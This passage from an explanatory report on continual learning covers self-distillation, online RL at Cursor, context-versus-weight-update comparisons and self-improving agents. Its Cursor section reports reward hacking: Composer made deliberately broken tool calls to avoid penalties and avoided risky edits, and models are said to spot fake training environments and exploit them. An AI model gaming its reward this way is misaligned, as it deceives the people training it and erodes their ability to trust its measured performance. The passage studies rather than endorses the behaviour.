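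The method takes about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long. It also depends on in-context learning, since the teacher has to make use of the expert's answer. A 3-billion-weight model was too weak a teacher and did worse with this method than with supervised fine-tuning, while a 14-billion-weight model did seven points better. The method also did poorly at turning a model that answers directly into one that reasons at length first. Staying close to old behaviour protects old abilities, but it may make it harder to learn a skill that requires very different behaviour, such as playing the saxophone in Patel's example.

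### A model that writes its own training data

Self-distillation still needs an expert, whereas in SEAL the model writes its own training material. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) gave a 7-billion-weight model a passage and had it list things that followed from it. They trained an adapter on the passage and the list, then asked the model questions about the passage without showing it the text again. They used reinforcement learning to reward the model for writing the lists that led to the best answers, so it gradually learned what kind of text it learns well from.

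Without training, the model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage alone raised this only to 33.5%. Adding lists written by the model gave 39.7%, lists written by the stronger GPT-4.1 gave 46.3%, and lists written by the model after reinforcement learning gave 47.0%. Training on 200 passages together gave 43.8%. Zweiger and colleagues think the updates for different passages interfered with each other.

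Zweiger and colleagues also gave the model eight passages in sequence, updating it after each one and retesting it on all the earlier ones. Its scores on earlier passages declined gradually but didn't collapse. SEAL had no protection against forgetting in this test, and the researchers suggest penalising updates that lower scores on earlier passages. The larger obstacle for a deployed model may be that SEAL's training requires questions with known answers for every passage. Each list also takes 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate, because the system has to train and test a copy of the model on it.

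### Fast and slow weights

*Nested Learning* (2025), from Google, changes the model instead of the training data. It builds on the idea that learning can happen at several speeds at once. An ordinary language model has only two, since its context changes with every token and its weights don't change after release. *Nested Learning* proposes a range of memories that update at speeds between these extremes. If one group of weights changed every 1,000 tokens and another every 100,000, then a million tokens would change the first group 1,000 times and the second only 10 times. The fast group could learn a new project's conventions while the slow group kept older knowledge. HOPE, a model built on this idea, also learns part of its own update rule.

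HOPE did better than standard transformers on several benchmarks, but the versions Google tested had only 760 million to 1.3 billion weights. The publication Transformer quotes the roboticist Chris Paxton, who thought HOPE was "far from use on anything more than toy tasks". Bing Liu, who expects the design to reduce forgetting only a little, told the publication that the idea was not new. Google's tests did not show whether HOPE could learn new skills in real-world settings, as an agent would need to. Slow weights don't avoid the problem of forgetting either, because they must eventually change for the model to keep anything permanently.

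### Losing the ability to learn

A network that remembers everything could still fail at continual learning if it gradually lost the ability to learn. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* by training an image network on thousands of small tasks in a row. Each task was to tell apart a new pair of object types, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not get harder, so a falling score would mean the network was learning less well.

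The network classified up to 88% of test images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did about as well as a simple linear network, or worse. Similarly, a simulated ant learning to walk by reinforcement learning improved for about 3 million steps, then got worse. After 20 million steps it failed every time, although nothing in its surroundings had changed.

Dohare and colleagues found that many of the network's units had stopped responding and that the weights had grown. In networks of this type, a unit that outputs zero for every input receives no gradient, so training can't bring it back. One remedy, L2 regularisation, shrinks every weight w slightly at each step:

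w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η · ∂L/∂w

λ sets the strength of the shrinking. Another method, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a tiny share of the least-used units to random values. Both methods kept the image network able to learn, apparently indefinitely.

Dohare and colleagues did not test language models, because repeating such long training with many settings would have cost too much. Language models commonly use normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range. Dohare and colleagues found that it made the loss of plasticity worse, whereas Andrew Lampinen lists layer normalisation among the things that reduce it. The type of normalisation and the type of network may both matter, so results from small image networks are a poor guide to whether, or how soon, a language model would stop learning.

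### Whether size solves the problem

Lampinen argues in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that researchers exaggerated forgetting because they studied small networks trained from scratch. Wider networks forget less, partly because the updates for different tasks point in directions that overlap less. The two-weight example has little room for directions that don't overlap, but two random directions in n dimensions typically overlap by only about 1/√n, or 1% with 10,000 dimensions. Extra weights also let a network fit more tasks. In the two-weight example, a third task with input (0, 1) and answer 5 would require w₂ = 5, and no pair of weights could solve all three tasks.

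Pre-training also reduces forgetting, and Lampinen says it helps more in larger models. He adds that a network that fails at an old task often still contains most of what the task requires, so retraining only the output layers can quickly restore the ability. Some apparent forgetting is therefore more like losing access to an ability than losing the ability.

His argument makes it unlikely that forgetting is a fundamental barrier, but it doesn't show that deployed models are safe from it. Transformer mentions some evidence that larger language models may forget more. The training stages before release, which Lampinen cites as proof that forgetting is manageable, use huge and varied datasets, and the developer can mix in old material or restart a stage. A deployed model may instead be updated on a week of repairs to one company's software. Shenfeld's Qwen model was pre-trained and had 7 billion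 weights, but it still lost 12 points after a single round of narrow fine-tuning.

Overlap between tasks also lets practice on one improve another. A network whose tasks never overlapped would forget nothing, but its earlier tasks would not help it learn later ones. Lampinen considers this kind of cumulative learning a larger problem than forgetting.

### How Cursor updates its models

Cursor has published the most detailed account of a product that keeps learning from its users. It began with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the company uses accepted and rejected suggestions as rewards. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for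 showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model learns to stay silent when p is below 25%. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needs only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next update. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, has a much harder job, and its updates take about five hours. Jackson and colleagues say the short cycle matters because the data then comes from the same, or nearly the same, version of the model that Cursor is training. Cursor wants this mainly to keep learning stable, but the results in *RL's Razor* suggest it should also limit forgetting. User reactions are a noisy signal, so each update needs a very large batch of them.

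Live training also avoids a weakness of simulated practice. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, says that models sometimes detect that an environment is fake and try tricks to earn a better reward there. But Composer learned to exploit the reward in live use too. Cursor originally discarded any example with an incorrect tool call, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the bad reward. Cursor then began counting those calls as failures. Later, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward after monitoring showed that the rate of edits was falling.

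Cursor's pre-release tests would probably not have caught either habit right away, since neither makes the model worse at writing code. The company needed people who watched how the model behaved and could change the reward.

Cursor also still does larger training runs, even though it updates its models frequently. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush describes how the company built that model from an open one, Kimi K2.5, through further pre-training on code and then large-scale reinforcement learning. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 is also based on Kimi K2.5. Regular updates improved a version between these larger runs, but Cursor did not just keep updating Composer 1.5.

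### What happens over hundreds of updates

At one update every five hours, a model would go through 100 updates in three weeks, so even small losses could add up. In the experiments with self-distillation, the average score for old abilities fell from 65.5 to 65.4 after training on tool use, and to 64.5 after training on chemistry. If every update removed the same proportion, 100 updates like the tool-use one would leave a score of about 56, and 100 like the chemistry one would leave about 14. Real losses might level off, or later training might reverse them, but a sequence of three skills is too short to tell.

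Losses this small are also hard to notice. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone can move a score by a point or two, so every version could pass a comparison with the one before it while the model slowly got worse. Comparing each version with the original would reveal the decline sooner, if the tests covered the abilities the model was losing.

Better evidence about long sequences of updates comes from narrower systems. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used five years of data from Bosch, where a model that predicts maintenance needs has to handle new product configurations while old ones stay in production. Across 25 configurations, continual-learning methods cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives that included ordinary fine-tuning. However, the model did the same task throughout, unlike a coding agent, whose tasks change.

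Experiments with self-distillation and sparse updates show that a language model with good training data can now learn new skills or facts in one update without serious damage. But no experiment with either method has shown that a model can learn hundreds of different skills in a row, or tested whether it would still learn the last as easily as the first. In a test of that kind, Dohare's image network with L2 regularisation kept getting better at learning new pairs of objects for at least 5,000 tasks.

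## Context and weight updates compared on the same tasks

Researchers usually study notes and weight updates with different models, tasks and feedback, so the gains are hard to compare. In 2026 several groups tested both with the same model on the same tasks. Their results conflict, and much of the conflict seems to come from differences in what the agent had to learn.

### Scoring each task before learning from it

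Mirtaheri and colleagues, from UC San Diego and Apple, ran the most controlled comparison. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, 109 tasks in four environments. It had to resolve the 22 xarray issues mentioned earlier, manage files in a suite of simulated apps (21 tasks), take measurements in a simulated laboratory (22) and repair faulty queries to a financial database (44). They ran each environment's tasks in five different orders.

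An agent that learns from a task before being tested on it may simply remember the answer. To avoid this, Mirtaheri and colleagues used test-then-train scoring. The agent makes 16 attempts at a new task, all with the same context and weights, and the share that succeed is the task's score, p. Only then can the agent learn from those attempts. If 6 of the 16 attempts at the fifth issue succeed, the score is 0.375, and any improvement in it comes from the first four issues. The agent then practises on the fifth issue for another round or two without being scored, and moves on. The final score is the average over all N tasks:

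S = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

Nobody shows the agent a correct solution. It learns only from its own attempts and from feedback such as how many tests passed.

The researchers compared a stateless baseline with 14 ways of learning. Four kept records of earlier attempts in the context, with different rules for which attempts to keep and what to do on reaching the limit of about 76,000 tokens. Two trained an adapter, one with GRPO and the other with SDPO. SDPO is a form of self-distillation in which the teacher copy of the model is given a successful attempt at the same task, or the feedback on a failed one, instead of an expert's answer. The remaining eight combined a context rule with a training method.

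### What context and training added

| Success rate (%) | xarray | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| SDPO alone | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| GRPO alone | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Best context rule alone | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Best context rule with SDPO | 35.2 | 76.8 | 50.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
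| Best context rule with GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

Context helped far more than training. The best rule kept one successful attempt per task and stopped adding records when the allowance was full. Mirtaheri and colleagues identified it after seeing the scores, which slightly overstates its performance. But even the worst rule averaged 43.5%, compared with 37.0% for GRPO.

The agent didn't need to remember much. When it reached the last xarray issue under the rules that also kept failed attempts, its context held records of only three to six of the 21 earlier issues. The app tasks came from seven templates with three variants each, so one successful record could show the agent most of what to do on the next variant of the same template.

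Adding GRPO to the best context rule raised average success by 2.2 points, which could be luck. It helped in 13 or 14 of the 20 combinations of environment and task order, and a fair coin gives at least 13 heads in 20 tosses about 13% of the time. The evidence that GRPO helps is stronger with a rule that also kept failed attempts and stopped adding when the context was full, where it raised success by 6.3 points and helped in all 20 combinations. In two further environments, with 32 and 64 tasks, context with GRPO beat context alone by 6.4 and 4.3 points, though the researchers tried only one task order in each.

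SDPO left the agent slightly worse on average than no learning at all, and much worse with the apps.

### Records that discourage checking

With records in context, the agent searched the code less in xarray, surveyed the laboratory less often and almost stopped consulting the apps' documentation. But it also skipped steps that every new task needs. On the database tasks, it increasingly submitted a repair without first running any queries, and it submitted more wrong answers as well as more right ones.

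GRPO reversed much of this. The agent with both records and GRPO also ran fewer database queries at first, but went back to running them as training continued. In the other environments it still looked up little, but it checked its work more often, for example by rerunning a test after changing the code.

One app task was to split a $119 electricity bill between the user and three roommates. In one attempt with records alone, the agent asked each roommate for $31.25 and submitted. In an attempt with both records and GRPO, it divided $119 by four to get $29.75, sent the requests, read them back and then submitted. Adding GRPO raised the number of successful attempts at this task from 10 of 16 to all 16, and the agent looked at the result before submitting in 44% of attempts, up from 6%.

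A record shows what worked on an old task, including any shortcuts that happened to do no harm there. GRPO rewards what works on the current task, so it can correct the agent when a shortcut fails. Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that SDPO does this less well because its teacher has already seen a solution or the feedback. The teacher has less need to explore, so the agent may learn to explore less too.

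This explanation is still a hypothesis. In the bill example, every attempt with GRPO succeeded, though fewer than half included the final check, so the check can't account for the whole improvement. Forcing the agent to check, or preventing it, would show how much the checks matter. Another useful test would be to give the agent a written instruction to run every query before submitting. If that worked as well as GRPO, the agent wouldn't need weight updates to fix this problem.

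### One small model and short series of tasks

The short series probably favoured context over weight updates. A record can help on the next task, while GRPO changes the adapter in small steps, eight per task, or 176 over 22 tasks and 352 over 44. The database series was the longest of the four and the only one in which GRPO alone beat the best context rule, by 0.4 points. This may be because training catches up over more tasks, or because database tasks suit it better.

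The amount of practice was also unrealistic. The agent attempted each task 32 times, or 48 times with SDPO, and a program graded every attempt, whereas a company usually wants a job done once. GRPO can't learn from a single attempt because it works by comparing several attempts at the same task. SDPO had more attempts but fewer training steps, three per task, so its poor result is evidence against this particular training setup more than against self-distillation in general.

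The study gives good reason to try context first when an agent works repeatedly in one environment, but the size of the advantage could be very different for a frontier model. A larger model may already check its work, which would leave GRPO less to correct, or it may make better use of the records and gain more from context.

It is less clear whether either route taught general skill. After one run, Mirtaheri and colleagues retested an agent on the xarray issues it had practised. It solved 43.8% with its adapter and records, 32.1% with only the adapter and 23.6% with only the records. Some of the learning was therefore in the weights, though the agent could have just memorised those particular repairs. When they moved agents to new environments, the old records improved success on xarray but reduced it on the apps, and the old adapters had mixed effects.

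### Tasks on which training did better

Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *CLaaS*. They gave Qwen3-8B instructions containing several complex rules, and another model tried to persuade it to break them. The attacking model changed its approach as Qwen3-8B improved. Qwen3-8B learned from a single attempt at each of 100 scenarios.

| Method | Rules kept in scenarios not yet reached (%) | Rules kept in all scenarios at the end (%) |
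|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | 27.2 |
| Examples in context | 28.3 | 24.1 |
| REINFORCE++ (reinforcement learning) | 37.0 | 43.9 |
| PPO (reinforcement learning) | 37.6 | 49.0 |
| SDPO (self-distillation) | 61.2 | 75.2 |

The final scores include scenarios the model had already trained on, so the middle column is a better test of what carried over. In that column too, SDPO followed the rules more than twice as often as the model with examples in context.

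The task probably explains much of the difference from the Apple study. A database agent needs to know how the tables fit together, and a record can supply that. The defending model already had the rules but needed to stop giving in to pressure, and examples of old attacks were a poor guide because the attacker kept adapting. The defender also didn't have to explore before answering, so any tendency of SDPO to discourage exploration would have done little harm.

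The training also reused each conversation many times. Fallah and colleagues found that REINFORCE++ improved as conversations stayed in the training pool for up to 25 updates but became unstable at 50, while SDPO could still use them at 50. Being able to reuse conversations for longer helps when each experience happens only once, but the study covers one narrow task and one way of putting examples in context.

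Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026), in *Continual-ARC*, tested the same Qwen3.5-9B as the Apple study, but on grid puzzles. Their series had 200 puzzles based on 25 hidden rules. Each rule returned eight times, always with a new grid. The agent paid one point for each wrong answer and each example it requested, and 16 points if it failed. Afterwards the researchers froze everything it had learned and gave it 100 new puzzles with familiar rules and 100 with unfamiliar ones. They measured the share of the cost that experience had saved:

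saving = (cost without experience − cost with experience) / cost without experience

An agent that pays 8 points for a puzzle without experience and 6 with it has saved 25%.

Qwen's own notes produced no measurable savings on either test. The researchers then had a stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash, write the notes, and instructed both models to store and reuse a program for each rule. This saved 34% on familiar rules but still nothing measurable on unfamiliar ones. Training an adapter to imitate GLM saved 57% on familiar rules and 29% on unfamiliar ones. The trained model solved 47 to 52 of the 100 puzzles with unfamiliar rules, up from between 13 and 26.

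Some of that improvement came from learning to use the harness, which had been hindering Qwen. In a simpler setup with no coding tools, the untrained model solved 31 of the unfamiliar puzzles. But the trained model did well even compared with that result, so it must also have become better at the puzzles.

This is strong evidence for Patel's view, because the same teacher, GLM, improved Qwen's general skill through weight updates but not through notes. The teaching wasn't equal, though, because Qwen had to find and apply the notes by itself, whereas the training showed it what GLM would do in the situations Qwen got into. The training also depended on a stronger teacher, which the most capable model doesn't have. Lenton and colleagues tried reinforcement learning and self-distillation without GLM, and neither succeeded.

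### New fields, changed facts and noisy evidence

In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, published in July 2026, Harrington and colleagues compared eight methods on Qwen3-8B as its tasks, or the facts behind them, changed in stages. After each stage, they tested the model on that stage and on earlier and later ones.

One series of tasks moved from using software tools to financial questions to biology. GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions, quickly raised accuracy on the financial questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of this gain disappeared after the biology stage. ACE's playbook showed a similar pattern. Self-distillation raised scores more steadily and was the only method to finish with all three at or above their starting levels.

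The prompt methods were at a disadvantage because GEPA carried one set of instructions from stage to stage and revised it for the current task. A real harness could avoid this by saving the financial instructions in a separate file and loading them for financial questions. The result therefore shows the danger of overwriting notes more than a limit on what notes can hold.

Another series used facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. GEPA learned the most changed facts but lost some that had stayed the same. Self-distillation learned few new facts and seemed to damage old ones, while GRPO learned some without that damage. However, many of the changes were only edits to wording or format. When Harrington and colleagues removed these and gave credit for partly correct answers, self-distillation no longer harmed the old facts, but it still failed to learn the new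 ones. GRPO still had the largest overall effect, but it scored only about 0.22 out of 1 on the final set of changes, compared with 0.17 without training.

For facts like these, looking them up works better than updating weights. *Beyond Endpoint Scores* (Choi, 2026) followed 4,739 changed facts over 24 months, using models with 1 billion to 3 billion weights. On multiple-choice questions, a system that retrieved the facts from a store averaged 99.9%. The best adapter averaged 97.9% on questions worded as in training and 94.7% on reworded ones. With retrieval, however, the store grew from 1,955 entries to 11,698, and accuracy on unrelated trivia fell by five points.

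Choi also found that the best training method could depend on when the methods were tested. One method retrained on every old fact each month, and another, which used less compute, did so only every six months. When the monthly method used a small adapter, it led by 4.9 points in month 23 but trailed by 13.1 points in month 24, just after the six-month method had retrained on every old fact. When the monthly method used a larger adapter, it led by about nine points on average, although the two were almost tied in the final month.

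Retrieval is easiest when a question names the fact it is about. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, introduces ImprintBench to test whether a system has absorbed new information. The benchmark draws on news, changes to open-source software and users' changing histories. A system has to replace outdated beliefs, combine new facts with old ones, recognise what it doesn't know and notice when a fact matters even though the question doesn't mention it. For example, someone who has said they are moving to Lisbon might later ask which winter coat to buy. A search for notes about coats could miss the move, and a model trained on the fact might not connect it with the question. ImprintBench exposed systematic failures in both retrieval and training methods, so near-perfect recall shouldn't be treated as a solution to continual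 learning.

Harrington and colleagues also tested learning from weak evidence. The model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. The model got worse with GRPO, probably because a price can fall after a good report, so the reward often favours a bad reading. GEPA produced generic advice about financial analysis that didn't help with later years. Self-distillation reached about 62% on future years. But with only 50 test reports per year, chance alone typically moves a score by about seven points, so it would take a much larger test to show that the model had learned anything about share prices.

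### Which kind of change favours which route

| What the agent faces | Route with the best evidence | Why it may not hold more widely |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated work in one repository, database or set of apps | Records in context, perhaps with GRPO (Mirtaheri and colleagues) | One 9-billion-weight model, with many graded attempts per task |
| Separate facts that change | Retrieval from a store (Choi) | Small models and direct questions |
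| A series of different fields | Self-distillation (Harrington and colleagues) | Three fields, and rivals that kept only one prompt or playbook |
| A weak trend hidden in noise | Possibly self-distillation (Harrington and colleagues) | Too few test cases to rule out chance |
| An opponent that keeps changing tactics | Self-distillation (Fallah and colleagues) | One narrow task, with feedback on every attempt |
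| New puzzles with unfamiliar rules | Training on a stronger model's answers (Lenton and colleagues) | Training without the teacher failed |

All of these comparisons used models with at most 9 billion weights. Studies of frontier models, such as *Continual Learning Bench*, have mostly left out weight updates. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) covers more kinds of work, with 120 series of five assignments each, written by more than 50 experts for 89 professional roles. An agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. It can carry notes and skills forward, but its weights stay frozen. The best of 17 combinations of model and harness, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 23.3% of the series, even with feedback and a second try after each failure. Nobody knows how much training on the same experience would have added to these scores.

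The missing experiment would give four copies of one frontier model several months of real work. One copy would keep notes, another would update its weights, a third would do both, and a fourth would do neither, as a baseline. All four would get the same feedback, and the three that learn would have equal computing budgets. Researchers would use test-then-train scoring and measure progress throughout, because Choi's ranking reversed within a month. Finally, they would move every copy to a company it had never worked for. If the copies that updated their weights increased their lead, especially at the new company, that would support Patel. If the other learning copy did as well with notes alone, Amodei's position would look much stronger. Only a company that controls a frontier model's weights, or an outside group with its permission, could run this experiment.

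## Do gains compound without a new training run?

An agent that learns from experience can still level off, as the agents in *EdgeBench* did. Its improvement can be open-ended only if what it learns also helps it learn more. Several research groups have tried to build such systems around a frozen model. Each system rewrites its own tools or code, tests the new version and starts the next round from there.

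### How gains add up

Suppose the first round of a fixed-weight loop adds 10 points to an agent's score, and every later round adds r times as much as the one before. After n rounds, the total gain is

10 × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹)

If an agent gains 10 points in the first round and each later gain is r times the previous one, the total approaches 10/(1 − r) for any r below 1. With r = 0.5, the rounds add 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total never passes 20 points. With r = 1, the agent gains 10 points every round, and with r above 1, each gain is larger than the last.

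| r | Total gain after 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17.5 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.9 | 27.1 | 65.1 | 95.8 |
| 1 | 30.0 | 100.0 | 300.0 |
| 1.1 | 33.1 | 159.4 | 1,644.9 |

An agent with r = 1.1 is only six points ahead of one with r = 0.9 after three rounds, but more than 1,500 points ahead after 30. Researchers therefore can't easily tell from a short experiment whether an agent's performance will soon level off or rise faster and faster.

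In practice r can change from round to round. An agent usually makes the easiest improvements first, which lowers r, while better tools may raise it. As a rough example, Claude Opus 4.8 gained 4.1 points on *EdgeBench* between the fourth and eighth hours and 1.5 points between the eighth and twelfth, so r was about 0.37 per four-hour round. If that ratio held, all later rounds together would add less than one point.

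### What researchers would have to measure

To estimate r, researchers would have to run a loop for many rounds with the same frozen model and the same budget each time, testing the agent after every round on tasks it had not practised. They would also need a scale with no maximum, such as odds, because an agent that scores 95% can gain only five more points, however fast it is improving. If every round multiplies an agent's odds of success by four, its score goes from 20% to 50%, 80% and then 94%, so the last round adds only 14 points even though the odds grew by the same factor as before.

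The ratio is also very uncertain when the gains are small. If one round adds 10 points and the next adds 5, with a margin of error of 3 points on each, r could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. Researchers would have to repeat the whole experiment several times to narrow that range.

Even a steadily rising score would not show that the agent was getting better at making improvements, because it might just be working through fixes it could have made in any order. For a cleaner test, researchers could give one copy of the model the tools and notes from round 10 and another copy the original ones, then have each improve the same third agent. If the copy with the later tools and notes improved it more, the earlier rounds had made that copy better at improving agents.

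### Why a frozen model might hit a ceiling

A frozen model can write notes, build tools, rewrite its harness and add to a stock of checked results, but how well it reasons with them depends on its weights, which don't change. It also relies on those weights to write every note, design every tool and decide when to use it. Better tools may bring out more of the model's ability, but on this argument any given model has a best set of tools and notes, and r falls towards zero as the agent approaches it.

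In some fields, though, the best set may have no practical limit. A model that makes mistakes when it multiplies long numbers can write a program that multiplies them perfectly. Software also accumulates. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents working on a shared codebase wrote a 100,000-line compiler over nearly 2,000 sessions.

Saving proved theorems extends what a model can do even further. If each new theorem uses the previous one twice, a proof of the 30th from scratch would have to repeat the proof of the first more than 500 million times (2²⁹). A model that saves each theorem it proves has to find only 30 short proofs, one at a time.

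A reliable checker also helps with steps that a model rarely gets right. If the model finds a necessary argument once in 1,000 attempts on average, 1,000 attempts have about a 63% chance of finding it, and the checker picks out the attempt that worked. More attempts won't help if the model has no chance of finding the argument. So what the model can achieve in a field with such a checker depends on the hardest step that nobody can break into smaller ones. There is no obvious limit on how many easier steps it can combine.

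This reply is weaker where results are hard to check or don't combine. An agent that edits videos can save its best clip, but it can't build the next one from it the way a mathematician builds on a theorem.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change would help. Nobody can prove this for most real changes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one behind ACE) replaced the proof with a test.

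Their system starts with one simple coding agent, which runs on a frozen model and has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing whole files. In each round, a program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a feature and adds it to its own code. The new version then attempts a set of coding tasks. It joins the archive as long as it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

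After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. The changes along its line of descent included finer editing tools and a routine that makes several attempts and has a model choose the best. Two of its ancestors scored lower than their parents, so a system that kept only agents that outscored their parents would not have produced it.

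In a second version, the original agent made all the changes and was never replaced by an improved one. Scores rose in the early rounds but soon levelled off, while the full system kept improving. This is good evidence that an agent can use its improvements to find further ones, which is the third step of the open-ended argument.

It doesn't show that r reached 1. Zhang and colleagues deliberately began with a very basic agent, which left many standard features to add. The final agent was about as good as the best open-source agent designed by people, and they don't know whether a longer run would have improved it further. They describe the system as "inherently limited" by the model it runs on.

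How much the evolved code helps depends on the model running it. The code raised o3-mini's score from 23.0% to 33.0% and the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 19.0% to 59.5%. With the simple starting code, both models had scored about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was used in the original run. The models differed mainly in how well they used better tools, as expected from the ceiling argument, although the code may also have suited Claude models better.

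Some of the improvements were fairly general. Code that had evolved on SWE-bench, where all the tasks are in Python, raised the score on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, from 14.2% to 28.9%. Code that had evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score by less, from 20.0% to 24.5%.

Later systems focus more on the ability to improve. A survey, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive all of an agent's descendants are. This measure is closer to r than the agent's own score is. The survey also covers Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while repairing software.

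The Darwin Gödel Machine can't alter its archive or its rule for choosing parents. Hyperagents, a 2026 system from some of the same researchers, can also rewrite its procedure for making changes. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls this kind of system fully open-ended and mentions gains in more than one field. But a system that can change anything may still run out of useful changes.

### Searching for better programs

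AlphaEvolve improves other programs rather than itself. Google DeepMind (2025) recommends it for fields where people can measure progress clearly. A person supplies a problem description, a starting program and a second program that scores solutions. Gemini models then propose changes to earlier solutions, and the system runs and scores the results. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that only the top-ranked correct programs go back into the database for the next round.

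According to Google Cloud, AlphaEvolve found a way to schedule tasks that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. It also made an important part of Gemini's software 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, faster training can improve AlphaEvolve itself, but only when Google trains a new model.

The recovered computing power could help sooner, though not by much. If Google's searches grew in proportion to its total computing power, and discoveries in proportion to searches, the next round would make 0.7% more discoveries than it otherwise would. r would then exceed 1 only if new improvements became less than 0.7% harder to find each round.

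Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), published a year after the system's launch, describes uses from physics to electricity grids. But people still have to set up each problem, which can be slow. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

### When changes to the harness stop helping

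*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can change both its harness and its weights. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the full log of each round and decides whether to rewrite the harness or train an adapter. A second model, gpt-oss-120b, does the task. In all three reported tasks, Sonnet began with the harness and switched to training when progress stalled.

| Task | First harness | Best harness, frozen weights | After weight updates |
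|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the charge in Chinese criminal cases (accuracy) | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| TriMul chip program (microseconds, lower is better) | about 14,300 | 12,483 | 1,017 |
| Removing noise from gene-activity data (score out of 1) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

Hebbar and colleagues conclude that weight updates supply knowledge of a field that no change to the harness can. Their results don't quite establish this, because the frozen model could do much better than it did with SIA's best harness. On TriMul, Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reached 2,061 microseconds with the same frozen model by reusing earlier solutions, which was six times as fast as the result from SIA's best harness. SIA therefore stalled at least partly because of how it searched.

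The gain in noise removal came from two lines of code that round the results to whole numbers and remove negative ones. The system wrote them only after its first weight update, but any frozen model could use them now. The legal result calls for extra caution because Hebbar and colleagues ran the training attempts on the test cases, so the model may have adapted to those particular cases.

The legal harness gives some support to the reply to the ceiling argument, because a frozen language model had in effect made a tool that could learn. Much of the harness was an ordinary text classifier that the system built and tuned, using a method that learns from labelled cases.

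SIA doesn't test whether a system gets better at improving, because Sonnet stays frozen. Hebbar and colleagues suggest, as future work, training the part that chooses between harness and weight updates.

### Proofs as accumulated memory

Formal mathematics is the best case for accumulating gains. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, a computer checks every step, so once one agent has proved a lemma (a smaller result that helps to prove a larger one), other agents can rely on it without rechecking its proof. Mathematics is cumulative because a proved theorem stays proved, as Binder (2026) points out in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*.

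In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The agents took 11 days and used about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Anthropic reports that earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively.

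The agents succeeded after they moved to a platform called Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026) says that its members at Columbia University helped build the platform. Prove2Me links every statement to the smaller statements its proof depends on, and keeps a plain-language description of each so that agents can search for it. An agent could see what the others had proved and which statements were ready to attempt. Prove2Me was in effect the team's external memory, and every proof in it had passed a check.

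The theorem count grew faster as the project went on. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports about 2,100 theorems by the second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth. The rate was roughly 1,000 a day at first, then 2,000, then nearly 4,000 until the end. If each theorem represented equal progress, r would be well above 1.

But the theorems were not equal, and the agents may have split the later work into smaller pieces. A more detailed plan would also have let more of them work at once. The total stopped rising because they had reached their goal, so nobody knows how long the acceleration would have lasted. They were also following a known route, since Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, a mathematician with a five-year grant to do the same job said that we learn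 nothing about mathematics itself from the result.

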